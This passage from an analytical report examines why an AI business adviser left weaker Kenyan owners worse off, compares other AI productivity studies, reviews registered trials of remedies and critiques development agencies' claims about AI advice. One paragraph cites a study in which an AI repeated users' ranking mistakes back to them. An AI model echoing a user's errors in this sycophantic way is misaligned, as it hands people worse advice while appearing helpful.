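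Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners were better at choosing advice that suited their business, while weaker owners chose generic ideas that cut their revenue or raised their costs. Two chat logs in the appendix illustrate such choices. A milk seller, a low performer, had raised prices after a supplier did and was losing customers. The adviser's suggestions included small free gifts, bulk discounts and buy-one-get-one-free offers, which could easily lose money on milk that now cost the seller more. The seller later tried yogurt and cheese, couldn't find a reliable supplier, and reported that customers disliked the new products.

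The owner of the fast-food stall, a high performer, was harder to persuade. This owner asked how many customers a new menu might drive away, tried one special meal before changing anything else, and pointed out that passengers passing through the minibus terminus were a poor source of feedback. The contrast fits the researchers' account, but these are two of about 280 users.

### Can discounts explain the loss?

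The keyword evidence has a weakness, because the researchers counted keywords in the same descriptions where they had found the pattern of discounts and advertising. They found the pattern by comparing the average description from owners with the adviser to the average from owners without it, then reading the pairs of descriptions that best matched this difference. A pattern that arose by chance in those descriptions could also have appeared in the keyword counts.

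The keywords are also crude. The program searched for "free", "discount", "offer" and the stems of "reduce" and "advertise", so it would count an owner who had reduced her debts or offered a new service.

High performers without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising more often than any other group, at 55%. The adviser raised the rate among low performers to about 53%. Since stronger owners were already doing these things about as often, discounts and advertising can't simply be mistakes that weak owners make. If they did harm, they must have been worse for weaker firms or carried out badly by weaker owners.

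Discounts and advertising were probably only part of the problem. Low performers offered the adviser did nearly 10% worse on average. If the loss had come only from the extra 12% who turned to discounts or advertising, each of them would have had to lose more than 80% of their revenue and profit. Even if the extra share were about 22%, the top of the confidence interval, each would have had to lose about 45%. This calculation may understate the role of discounts, because some owners who would have cut prices anyway may have cut them further on the adviser's suggestion, which the keywords can't show.

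### Ten suggestions and two owners

An invented example shows how the same advice could help one owner and hurt another. Suppose an adviser makes ten suggestions. Each good one would raise the owner's profit by 10%, and each bad one would lower it by 10%. An owner carries out one of them. If *p* is the chance that she picks a good one, the expected change in her profit is:

10% × *p* − 10% × (1 − *p*) = 20% × *p* − 10%

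Given the same advice, an owner who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time can expect to gain 6%. An owner who does so 50% of the time can expect to neither gain nor lose, and one who does so 30% of the time can expect to lose 4%.

Suppose Amina and Brian own identical businesses. Amina is four times as likely to pick a given good suggestion as a given bad one. Brian is twice as likely to pick a given bad suggestion as a given good one, perhaps because the bad ones are easier to carry out. Their results depend on how many of the ten suggestions are good.

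| Good suggestions out of ten | Amina picks a good one | Amina's expected change | Brian picks a good one | Brian's expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 11% | −7.8% |
| 5 | 80% | +6.0% | 33% | −3.3% |
| 8 | 94% | +8.8% | 67% | +3.3% |
| 10 | 100% | +10.0% | 100% | +10.0% |

If five of the ten suggestions are good, the two owners gain only 1.3% on average, which a trial of 640 firms would almost certainly fail to detect. Brian has a net gain once seven are good. If all ten are good, judgment makes no difference and the gap between the owners disappears.

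Better advice therefore helps Brian more than Amina in this example, but only if he keeps acting on it as often as before, and he may not. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment comparing an AI that advised on every financial decision with one that advised only on some. The selective AI made users who saw themselves as experts more willing to accept advice, but tended to make others less willing.

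Brian would also do better to ignore the adviser whenever fewer than seven suggestions are good. He loses money only because he doesn't know how badly he chooses. Real owners may find it hard to learn how badly they choose. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people could judge how reliable an AI assistant was only after they were told the right answers. A shop owner seldom gets such clear answers from her sales.

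People rarely carry out a suggestion exactly as given, so the example is too simple in that respect. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees revised a pension portfolio after an AI recommended a different one. The typical person who made a change went only about half as far as the AI recommended, and also made changes it had not suggested. In a business, the result would depend heavily on what the owner adds or leaves out. For example, a discount for bulk buyers may work where the same discount for everyone does not.

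### Other reasons a weaker firm might lose

Unlike Amina and Brian, the Kenyan owners did not have identical businesses. Suppose Brian chooses as carefully as Amina, but only one of the ten suggestions would work in his shop, compared with five in hers. He would then pick a good one 31% of the time and lose 3.8% on average, almost the same as the loss from poor judgment. Revenue and profit alone can't show whether the weaker firms chose poorly or had fewer suggestions that would work for them, and they differed from stronger firms in several ways that could have made the same advice worse for them.

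**Thin margins.** Before the trial, the average firm kept about 48% of its revenue as profit. If such a firm cuts prices by 10% without selling more, its profit falls by 21%. To make up the loss, it would have to sell 26% more, assuming its costs rise in line with sales. A firm that keeps only 20% of its revenue would lose half its profit and would have to double its sales. The appendix gives no separate margins for the weaker firms, but if theirs were thinner, a discount that raises a stronger firm's profit could easily lower a weaker firm's. This difference would also explain why stronger owners could offer discounts so often and still do well.

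Weak local demand may be part of the explanation. A price cut brings in more money only if there are enough extra customers nearby. A stall may be a low performer because it is in a poor location, and its owner could lose money even after cutting prices carefully. The published analysis doesn't separate the effects of poor locations from those of poor decisions.

Weaker owners may have lacked the money to follow the advice. In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues noted that many of the adviser's recommendations were costly to carry out, and that hard problems often take capital to solve. A lack of money alone would explain why weaker owners gained less, but not why they lost, since an owner can ignore a suggestion she can't afford. She could lose, though, if she started on one and ran out of money halfway through. Weaker owners may also have chosen discounts, which cost nothing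 up front, because they couldn't afford the other suggestions rather than because of poor judgment.

**Lost time.** The chats took little time, since the typical low performer received about 1,100 words from the adviser in total, which takes around five minutes to read. Carrying out the advice could have taken far longer. The milk seller had to look for suppliers, sell unfamiliar products and ask customers what was wrong with them, while still running the original business. The survey questions on time management don't show whether this happened, because the one sign of an effect disappeared after correction.

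**Weaker owners may have received worse advice.** The researchers compared the length, topic and meaning of the adviser's replies in the two groups, but did not measure whether the advice was right for the business. In an experiment in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items by their usefulness for survival and then consulted an AI. Those whose first rankings were less accurate got worse advice, because the AI repeated some of their mistakes. Something similar could happen to an owner who has misread her problem. If she tells the adviser her prices are too high when her real trouble is spoiled stock, it will probably help her cut her prices.

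Judgment still seems to be part of the explanation, because high performers described more specific changes after receiving much the same advice. But this evidence comes from keyword counts, which a shortage of money or customers could also explain. To test these explanations, researchers could give some weaker owners a cash grant along with the adviser. If those owners stopped losing money, poor judgment would be a less likely cause. Researchers could also pick one suggestion at random for each owner to try, which would show whether discounts harm weaker firms more than stronger ones when owners don't choose them.

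Earlier performance is also only a rough guide to who was harmed. In the working paper, Otis and colleagues used machine learning to predict the adviser's effect on each owner from several traits, then split the sample at the median prediction. The share of high performers was 34 percentage points larger in the half expected to benefit more. Since high performers make up half the sample, they were about a third of the half expected to benefit less.

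### Why weaker workers gained in other trials

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best known of the earlier studies in which AI helped weaker workers most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little. Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals, some of whom had access to ChatGPT. Access raised writing quality by 0.45 standard deviations and cut writing time by 0.83 standard deviations, and the weaker writers gained most.

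Both studies used early models, as the Kenyan trial did, but the work was different, which could explain the opposite results. The support agents had customers with problems and the writers had assignments, so they didn't have to decide what to work on. The AI's suggestions were also mostly good enough to use, as in the bottom row of the table about Amina and Brian, so a weak writer could produce a good paragraph by copying one. A shop owner has to choose which problem to work on, choose among several answers and then carry one out with her own money.

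A study of 758 consultants shows that the quality of the suggestions matters even when the task is fixed. On tasks the AI could do well, the weaker half of the consultants improved by 43% and the stronger half by 17%. But on tasks beyond the AI's ability, consultants with AI could do worse than those without it.

The trial by Cruces and colleagues comes closer to the Kenyan setting. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and asked them to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Participants studied several sources of information, then wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Better-educated participants outscored less educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139 with it.

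This experiment makes some explanations of the Kenyan result less likely. The participants lived in a middle-income country, differed widely in education and worked on a business problem, and the weaker ones still gained most. Better-educated participants used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for instance by writing more detailed prompts, but this only kept the gap between the two groups from closing completely. The important difference from the Kenyan trial may be that participants only had to propose a solution in an email, which graders scored, and never had to try it on real customers. Less educated people may write a good plan with AI and still lose money when they carry it out, which this experiment could not show.

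Other studies also suggest that the type of task matters. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that less skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled users tend to benefit more as tasks become complex and open-ended. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of generative AI. The gap between stronger and weaker workers narrowed in seven, including those on customer support, writing, legal work and consulting, and widened in the three on investment analysis, debating and the Kenyan businesses.

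Software development doesn't fit this division neatly. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, an AI coding assistant raised completed tasks by 26% on average, and less experienced developers gained more. But Cruces and colleagues note that in data on more than 160,000 developers, the gains went mostly to experienced ones. The larger study was not an experiment, and it may have captured more of the work that developers choose for themselves.

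In a model by Benzell and Myers, the same technology can first narrow the gap between workers and then widen it as it improves. In a simple version, a job requires two skills, such as thinking of ideas and judging them, and output is the square root of their product. A strong worker with a level of 4 in both skills produces 4, and a weak worker with a level of 1 in both produces 1, so the gap is 3. An AI that produces ideas at level 4 raises the weak worker's output to 2 and adds nothing for the strong one, which cuts the gap to 2. With a better AI that produces ideas at level 16, the weak worker produces 4 and the strong worker 8. The gap widens to 4 because output still depends on each worker's own judgment, which the AI hasn't replaced.

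The model can explain why strong owners might gain more from an adviser with plenty of ideas, but not why weak owners would lose. It assumes that people use AI only for tasks it does better than they do, so nobody can end up worse off. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that the results for the Kenyan owners and the consultants conflict with this assumption, and suggest that some users were wrong about what the AI could do. Brian makes the same kind of mistake when he acts on advice he would be better off ignoring.

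None of these studies isolates the effect of task type. The Kenyan trial differs from the customer-support and writing studies in its tasks, its users and its measure of success, and any of these could explain part of the contrast in results. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would randomly assign owners like those in Kenya to either a fixed task, such as writing an advertisement, or an open one, such as raising next month's profit, each with and without AI.

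## Can tools be designed to protect weaker users?

The weaker Kenyan owners may have chosen the wrong advice, lacked the money to carry out better advice, or had margins too thin to absorb a mistake. Each explanation suggests a different change to the tool or to the way people get it. Researchers have set up six trials of such changes but don't appear to have published results from any of them.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | Trial | Size | State in December 2026 |
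|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach owners to use AI | Poor questions, uncritical use | Chile | About 900 owners | Planned end date passed in October |
| Narrow the adviser's task | Too many suggestions to choose from | Kampala, Uganda | 332 owners | Runs to December 2027 |
| Correct overconfidence | Owners misjudge how well they are doing | Indonesia | 600 firms | Final survey in 2027 |
| Use voice in place of text | Trouble reading and typing, no smartphone | Tanzania | 3,000 people, 1,200 to be interviewed | Results due in 2027 |
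| State the risks of advice | Losses the user did not expect | Northern Nigeria | 1,680 households | Runs to December 2027 |
| Add a human go-between | Nobody to check or explain the advice | Kenya | Pilot | Runs to January 2027 |

A remedy protects weaker users if they end up no worse off than similar people without the tool. To show that the remedy is the reason, a trial also needs a group that gets an ordinary AI adviser without the remedy. Only one of the six trials, the Nigerian one, has such a group so far. The public entries for the four trials with business owners list no comparison between stronger and weaker firms, although researchers can keep parts of a plan private.

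### Teaching owners to use AI

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which some people lost out with AI because they used it badly. Participants, who stood in for early-career workers, studied a technical subject on their own, some with ordinary materials and some with a large language model. The model raised performance on average, but people skilled at working with AI gained a lot, while people without that skill gained little or did worse. Giving participants concept maps, which are diagrams of how the ideas in a subject fit together, narrowed the spread of results. This is good for weaker users only if the maps raised the lowest results and did not just hold back the highest.

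*AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) is a registered trial in Chile with about 900 owners of very small firms who use a free online training platform. Half are invited to a short course on marketing, stock, record-keeping and financial planning, which teaches each subject through examples of how to prompt an AI. The other half get nothing until the last survey, six months later. The researchers planned to measure how much owners use AI, how well they write prompts, what business practices they follow, and their revenue and profit. The registry entry dates from October 2025 and contains no results.

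Learning to write better prompts may not help an owner who struggles to choose among the answers. The course could even do harm if owners who would have left chatbots alone start following advice that doesn't suit them. A good result would be that owners who were doing badly beforehand use AI more and earn at least as much as similar owners who didn't take the course. If they use AI more and earn less, the problem seen in Kenya has recurred despite the training.

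The Chilean trial may be too small to detect the course's effect. In the Kenyan trial, the standard deviation of monthly profit was slightly larger than the mean. With that spread and 450 owners in each group, the smallest average gain the Chilean trial could reliably detect is about 20% of profit. If only 30% of invited owners take the course, as with Mehmood's text course, their profits would have to rise by about two-thirds for the trial to detect the effect. Adjusting for earlier profits would lower these figures a little. Many owners in the comparison group will also use AI without the course. *The Effect of Beliefs on Generative-AI Adoption by Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025), the entry for a sister experiment, reports that 29% of 204 Chilean entrepreneurs surveyed in May 2025 already used AI frequently. That experiment tests whether a two-minute message about what AI can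 do for a business leads more owners to adopt it.

### Narrowing the adviser's task

Otis and colleagues argue in *MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East* that AI widens gaps between stronger and weaker users when problems are broad and poorly defined. If so, a tool that advises on one part of the business might do less harm than one that advises on anything. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in Kampala of a tool designed to help business owners understand their customers and raise demand. Half of the 332 owners got access for a year starting in November 2025, and the researchers are comparing their business practices, sales and profits with those of the other half.

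The idea follows an earlier trial with human advisers. Anderson, Chintagunta and colleagues (*Do Marketers Matter for Entrepreneurs?*, 2021) randomly matched 530 Ugandan firms with volunteer professionals from more than 60 countries, who advised them by video call, phone and WhatsApp for two to six months. Another 400 firms got no volunteer. The 136 firms matched with marketing specialists had monthly sales 51.7% higher and profits 35.8% higher than the firms without a volunteer. Firms matched with consultants or other professionals did not grow significantly more than the firms without a volunteer.

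These gains are very large and probably overestimated. The marketing group was small, and by the end only 605 of the 930 firms were still operating and had complete data. The researchers also picked the 930 from more than 4,000 owners who answered a recruitment survey, all of whom spoke conversational English and wanted a volunteer's help.

The marketers spent more time than other volunteers on the product itself and helped owners sell something better at a higher price. The weaker Kenyan owners, by contrast, turned to discounts and advertising. A tool for raising demand could suggest better products or lower prices, and its usefulness depends on which. The Ugandan owners who already knew their market well, or had more resources, also gained most from a marketer. An AI, like an adviser on another continent, has to rely on the owner for local facts, even if it covers a narrower subject.

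The Kampala trial has no group with a general chatbot, so if weaker owners do well, the reason could be the narrow task or a better model than the one the Kenyan owners had in 2023. A loss among weaker owners would show that narrowing the task is not enough to protect them. But the trial has about half as many owners as the Kenyan one, so it could easily miss a loss as large as the one in Kenya.

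### Correcting overconfidence

Owners who overrate their business have little reason to doubt the decisions that are holding it back. Seither (2022), in *Keeping Up with the Joneses*, found that 76% of owners at the bottom of the range in Mozambique overestimated how well their firms were doing relative to others. In an experiment with about 300 micro-firms in city markets, some owners learned how their firm compared with others. Among the worst performers, this closed almost 43% of the gap with average and top firms. Owners worked more hours, changed how they set prices and cooperated more with their main business partners. The 43% estimate is based on few owners, since the worst performers were only part of the sample.

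Showing firms how they compare doesn't always help them. *Information Constraints and Technology Efficiency* (2023) describes two field experiments in Britain in which researchers told firms how well their websites performed against a benchmark. The information had a limited effect overall, and the paper concludes that a lack of information was not the main reason some firms lagged. A British firm with a weak website may know about it and have other priorities, whereas the owners in Mozambique were mistaken about their business as a whole.

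In *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, Cirera and colleagues (2026) divide 600 unregistered firms into four equal groups. One gets an AI assistant, one gets software for managing the whole business, one gets both, and one gets neither. Firms with any of the tools also receive phone messages that compare them with others in their industry and explain how to register. The researchers hope the comparisons will persuade overconfident owners to adopt the tools. Adopting the tools is different from being careful about advice, and the comparisons could make owners less careful. An owner who learns that she is behind may follow more of the assistant's suggestions, including the bad ones.

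Since no group gets the messages alone, the trial can't isolate their effect. If all three groups with tools improve by about the same amount, the messages are a likely cause, since all three received them. If none improves, that would be weak evidence against the remedy. With 150 firms in each group, the trial can reliably detect an effect on profit of about 0.32 standard deviations, or roughly a third of average profit if profits vary as they did in Kenya. The researchers' own power calculation in the registry still has placeholders instead of numbers. Their main outcomes are business registration and the use of digital tools, and sales and profits are secondary.

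### Voice in place of text

Everyone in the Kenyan trial could read and type well enough to use a chat adviser. Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026), in *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, are testing tools for people who may not. Their trial in Tanzania uses a free Swahili phone line run by Viamo, which works on the simplest handset. The researchers recruited 3,000 business owners and would-be owners, half of them women, through a recorded survey on the line itself. They then formed four equal groups:

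- five recorded lessons, told as dramas, about loans and about taking payments by phone
- a voice AI called AVA that answers spoken questions, with five free calls a month for six months
- both the lessons and AVA
- neither.

No group gets a text chatbot, so the trial can't show whether voice protects people better than text. It can show whether people like these gain anything from a voice AI, and whether they gain more from it than from recorded lessons. The comparison with the combined group is already compromised, because AVA's position in the phone menu meant that few people in that group reached it.

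The researchers expect the lessons to do more for owners' knowledge of credit, and AVA to do more for their confidence and sense of having somewhere to turn. Greater confidence is good if owners solve more problems, but an owner who feels surer and borrows more may end up worse off. According to IPA's *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI to Enhance Financial Literacy*, research in Malawi found that more than two-thirds of customers eligible for digital loans didn't understand key terms such as late fees. The best sign would be people in the AVA group borrowing for their businesses and repaying on time. More borrowing along with more missed payments would be evidence of harm, but the researchers asked only part of the sample about repayment trouble.

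Income is a secondary outcome, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory. They plan to interview about 300 people from each group, which would let them detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. That is more than twice the loss among weaker Kenyan owners, so the trial could miss a loss of that size. Only 1,757 of the 3,000 participants agreed to a follow-up call, and the researchers hope to reach 1,200. If people who liked AVA are more likely to answer, the results will make it look better than it is. The researchers also filed their plan in June 2026, after looking at usage logs, but they disclose this, and the logs contain no information about income.

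### Stating the risks of advice

A bag of fertilizer that earns a farmer $8 on average can lose her $37 in a drought year, and an adviser that gives only the average doesn't warn her of that risk. The Nigerian trial by Chamberlin and colleagues is the cleanest test of any remedy here, because every farmer in it can use the same chatbot, on Telegram and in the local language. The groups differ only in the risk information they get from the chatbot and in how the researchers introduce it.

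In 60 villages, the chatbot recommends a fertilizer package and gives a single estimate of the return. In another 60, it also explains how the return could vary with harvests and prices, and its advice takes that risk into account. Farmers in a third set of 60 get this second version and a short video explaining risk. In the last 60, farmers get the second version after playing a game in which they choose how much fertilizer to buy, see what their choice earns, and win real rewards. The game encourages them to ask the chatbot how likely a good or bad return is. The video group lets researchers test whether playing the game works better than hearing about risk for a similar amount of time.

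The earlier trial by Oyinbo and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, because farmers seem to have used the information sensibly. Those who had used less fertilizer than their plots needed added about 26 kg of nutrients per hectare after seeing the range of maize prices, while those already at or above the recommended dose responded less or cut back. But only the wealthier half of households bought more fertilizer. The tool also showed only price risk because it could not use local rainfall records, whereas the new chatbot covers the harvest as well.

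The results will need careful interpretation. If poorer farmers buy less fertilizer once they know the risks, the warning may have worked as it should, but in a season of good rain they will harvest less than neighbours who bought more, and the warning will look like a mistake. The fairest test is whether the warning saves farmers at least as much money in bad conditions as it costs them in good ones, and one or two harvests may not include any bad conditions. The trial is also only moderately large. Under the assumptions used earlier for farm trials, it could reliably detect a yield difference of about 11% between any two groups, or about 9% if the researchers pool the three groups that hear about risk.

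Because nobody in the trial goes without the chatbot, it can't show whether farmers are better off with AI than without it.

### A human go-between

An agent who knows the farmer could stop her from following bad advice or help her carry out good advice. In the Kenyan pilot described by J-PAL, a WhatsApp tool answers farmers' questions and sends summaries of those questions to their agripreneur.

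Farmers in the comparison group also have an agripreneur, so the pilot tests only what AI adds to a human adviser. If farmers in the planned larger trial who get the advice without the summaries do worse than those whose agripreneur can see their questions, that would be evidence for keeping a person informed. The trial in Uttar Pradesh left open how using an agent compares with self-service. The Ethiopian Farmer.Chat trial in the AEA RCT Registry comes closer to testing this.

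Go-betweens have interests too. The pilot runs within a programme of OCP, a Moroccan fertilizer group, and agripreneurs deliver inputs to the farmers they advise. Summaries of farmers' problems could help an agripreneur stock the right seed, but also sell fertilizer that a farmer doesn't need. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to measure farmers' profits as well as their purchases.

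A go-between may also achieve very little. *The role of local promoters in helping microentrepreneurs* reports a trial with 994 business owners in ten Colombian cities, in which promoters from nearby universities encouraged owners to use a free training app. The share using the app rose by 4 percentage points, and those who used it barely engaged with the course. A year later, the promotion had no significant effect on owners' use of financial services or on whether they had registered their firms.

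### What people ask when a chatbot has no limits

While these trials run, operators are publishing usage figures. The International Labour Organization has a WhatsApp business adviser called SABY, built on its own training materials. *Africa's Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that 838 entrepreneurs had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with SABY by July 2026, but points out that these numbers can't show whether anyone earned more or avoided a costly mistake.

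In Rwanda, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, offered people who had received about $1,000 a chatbot based on ChatGPT, with few limits on what they could ask. From November 2025 to April 2026, 832 people sent it 21,169 messages, voice notes, photographs and menu choices, about 25 each, according to GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026). Recipients asked about the programme and about spending the money, as the charity had expected, but also about quarrels with a spouse, a child's cough and which neighbours to be wary of. Take-up is unclear, because another GiveDirectly account, *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 832 as the number offered the chatbot, not the number who used it.

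The charity found three weaknesses that matter most for the poorest users. The chatbot's Kinyarwanda was unreliable. Voice notes, which people who read poorly depend on, worked slowly or not at all. And the chatbot had much more information about Kigali, the capital, than about the villages where recipients live and trade. The Tanzanian trial is relevant to the voice problem, but better voice features won't add local information, such as the price of goats in a particular village.

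GiveDirectly's chatbot also refers people who raise dangerous topics, such as self-harm or abuse, to a call centre, and staff monitor the conversations. These safeguards are unlikely to catch an ordinary bad business idea. One recipient asked which business makes quick profits. A commenter on the forum post put that question to Anthropic's Claude, which suggested poultry, with starting costs of 1 to 2.5 million Rwandan francs. That could use up an entire transfer, and the commenter noted that the birds could be a liability without disease treatment, housing and protection from theft.

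GiveDirectly has one story, about a woman named Latifah who says she put $300 into her farm and her weekly profit rose from $5 to $30. She had the cash as well as the chatbot, and the charity hasn't been collecting detailed economic data at this stage.

GiveDirectly plans to test different prompts, then compare recipients who get cash with recipients who get cash and the chatbot. It says it won't expand the chatbot unless economic outcomes improve. The comparison could also help explain the Kenyan result. If recipients with the chatbot do worse than those with cash alone, a shortage of money can't be the only reason AI advice leaves some people poorer.

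## Do the results support the claim that AI advice benefits everyone?

Organizations larger than GiveDirectly are promoting AI advice for poor countries more confidently, but few can cite evidence that it raises incomes.

### What the advocates claim

In October 2025, Bill Gates wrote in *Three tough truths about climate* that poor farmers will have access, by about 2030, to "better advice than anything that's available to the richest farmers today". *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, a 2025 World Bank blog post, describes generative AI as a way to give smallholders personal advice "regardless of literacy, language, or location".

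The bank went further in August 2026, when it published the *World Development Report 2026*. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline" and that small, cheap tools could bring farm advice, medical care and schooling "within reach of millions". In the report, the bank writes that the question is "no longer whether generative AI can deliver the right advice" to smallholders, only whether institutions will invest enough in data and safeguards.

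Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed $200 million in grants, credits and technical help over four years. Most of it is for health, and a smaller part is for making Anthropic's Claude models better at answering farming questions. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* describes a plan to get weather and crop disease forecasts to 100 million smallholders within three years.

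These organizations claim that good advice will soon be within almost everyone's reach, but none writes that every user will gain. The World Bank warns that AI could increase inequality within countries, and the Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity* concedes that impact "isn't inevitable". For everyone to benefit, the advice must reach people, it must be good, and they must be able to act on it. Their gains must also not come at other people's expense, and the money spent on the advice must not be able to do more good elsewhere.

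### The evidence they give

The largest reported gains come from Virtual Agronomist. Its developer, iSDA, reports that users' profits were 2.7 to 4.7 times as high as before they had the tool, a rise of 170% to 370%. In the Kano trial, where a lottery decided which villages got RiceAdvice, similar plot-level advice raised profit by 10%. iSDA's before-and-after comparison also picks up changes in weather and prices. The World Bank's 2026 report warns that the farmers who sign up may be unusual, but the 2025 blog post cites the 4.7 figure as part of a "compelling" body of evidence without that warning.

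The bank's main example of what farm-level advice adds is a service in Ethiopia that gave more than 50,000 farmers plot-specific fertilizer recommendations in place of standard ones. The bank reports that wheat yields rose 38% but doesn't say whom it compared these farmers with. The randomized trials that compared tailored with general advice found a gain of only 7% in Kano and no detectable difference from the photograph service in India and Kenya.

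Gates's evidence is the monsoon forecast that about 40 million Indian farmers received by text in 2025. He writes that this one message "saved millions of acres of crops". This is a guess, since the texts had no comparison group, but it could be true. If each farmer has two acres, 2 million acres would be one acre in 40. When the Gates Foundation writes of "meaningful boosts" in yields and incomes, it links to Virtual Agronomist and the same forecasts.

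The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) relies on farmers' praise and on 3 million downloads of MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot from the state of Maharashtra. The downloads suggest that farmers want such a tool, but they don't show that anyone's harvest or income changed. In its announcement, Anthropic promises crop datasets and benchmarks, which will help to show whether a model answers farming questions correctly, but not whether farmers earn more.

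The World Bank cites two randomized trials. The Odisha trial, with an estimated $9 to $15 of benefit for each dollar spent at scale, is good evidence, but it tested recorded messages and a hotline, not a chatbot. The other is a Kenyan trial of an AI adviser, which the bank misreports. It writes that the adviser "was successful in improving business performance", except among less profitable firms that "struggled to use AI tools effectively", which implies that the worst outcome was no improvement. According to the abstract of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser had no detectable average effect and made weaker firms do nearly 10% worse, and the questions owners asked do not appear to explain the gap between weaker and stronger firms.

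For farmers, this question is still open, although the World Bank considers it settled. The Nakuru trial, registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, runs until the end of December 2026.

### Reach, quality and the means to act

Some of the best evidence against "regardless of location" comes from the World Bank. Its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that about 2.2 billion people are offline and that low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use. Its *Harnessing AI for Agricultural Transformation* reports that only 15% of rural Africa has internet access. The 2025 blog post adds that in many countries in sub-Saharan Africa fewer than 10% of farmers use any digital farm technology, even after investors put in $1.5 billion over a decade. It also reports that digital climate advice "serves" 62% of Kenya's farmers. That figure may be so much higher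 because serving a farmer can mean little more than sending her a message.

Among firms, AI is spreading without much help from charities. In World Bank surveys of six developing countries, about 20% of registered firms with at least five workers had recently used a chatbot for business, compared with 34% in the United States. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their accounts by hand, 21% use AI in some form. These surveys leave out most owners like those in the Kenyan trial, since more than half of workers in poorer countries are self-employed. But if these owners also take up AI, many will be using general chatbots that nobody has adapted for them.

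The quality of AI advice is harder to guarantee than the blog post implies. According to the post, an extension agent or agronomist checks the answers in most current services before they reach farmers. An extension agent who uses the service can check the advice before passing it on, but nobody can check a spoken reply that reaches a farmer five to eight seconds after the question. As an example of the danger, the World Bank describes advice that would be sound in Kenya's Great Rift Valley but harmful on the plains of Bihar.

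The weakest premise is probably that people can act on the advice. Gates notes that smallholders get about 80% less from an acre than American farmers do, so they would need to grow five times as much per acre to catch up. In pooled trials, digital advice has raised yields by about 4%. Even if the advice became as good as Gates predicts, most of the gap would remain, because a lot of it comes from differences in fertilizer, seed, water and credit.

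### When everybody gets the same advice

Trials compare people who have a tool with people who don't, usually when few others around them have it. If everyone had it, prices and competition would change too. Nobody appears to have run a trial of AI advice big enough to measure those changes, so what follows is based on reasoning rather than trial results.

If half the farmers in an isolated district get advice that raises their harvest by 4%, the district's total harvest rises by 2%, and buyers will take the extra only at a lower price. The size of the price drop depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of *e*, the new price is the old one multiplied by 1.02^(−1/*e*).

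| Elasticity of demand | Price | Revenue of advised farmers | Revenue of other farmers | Gap a trial would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (buyers want little more) | −3.9% | 0.0% | −3.9% | 4% |
| 1 | −2.0% | +2.0% | −2.0% | 4% |
| 2 (buyers want much more) | −1.0% | +3.0% | −1.0% | 4% |

A trial that compared the two halves of the district would find the same 4% gap in every row. That gap would look like a 4% gain in revenue from the advice, even in the first row, where advised farmers gained nothing and the others lost. If all the farmers got the advice and the elasticity were 0.5, every farmer's revenue would fall by 3.8%.

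The example above is a deliberately bad case, and falling prices would hurt some farmers less. Farmers who eat most of what they grow keep most of the benefit of a bigger harvest. Export crops such as cashews sell at roughly the same price however much one district grows. Cheaper food also helps everyone who buys it, including landless labourers and poor people in towns. Producers don't always lose when prices fall. The fishermen in southern India earned more once they had phones, even though fish became cheaper. The farmers most likely to lose are those who sell their crop locally and don't get the advice, and these farmers often have no smartphone.

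Shops could harm each other more directly. Suppose ten food stalls beside a bus terminus all have the profit margin of the average firm in the Kenyan trial. If one stall cuts its prices by 10%, it might make up the loss by taking customers from the other nine. If all ten make the same cut, customers have no reason to switch stalls, and each stall's profit falls by 21% unless people buy more food overall, though customers pay less. A trial that advised only one stall could therefore record a gain, even if the same advice would reduce every stall's profit when all ten followed it.

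Rivals are quite likely to get the same advice. In Kenya, the adviser's replies to weaker and stronger owners were so similar that a computer program could not tell them apart. Some advice can still benefit all of them. For example, a stall that throws away less food earns more without taking customers from others.

An AI model may also spread mistakes more widely than a dealer. A dealer who recommends the wrong herbicide ruins crops near one shop, but a model can give the same wrong answer to every farmer who asks. If somebody notices the mistake, though, the operator can correct it for all users at once, which is faster than retraining thousands of dealers.

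Researchers could measure some of these effects by randomly assigning whole markets to have the adviser offered to none, a tenth or nearly all of their shops. If advised shops gained less when most of their rivals had it too, or if unadvised shops did worse than shops in markets without the adviser, small trials would overestimate the overall benefit.

### What else the money could buy

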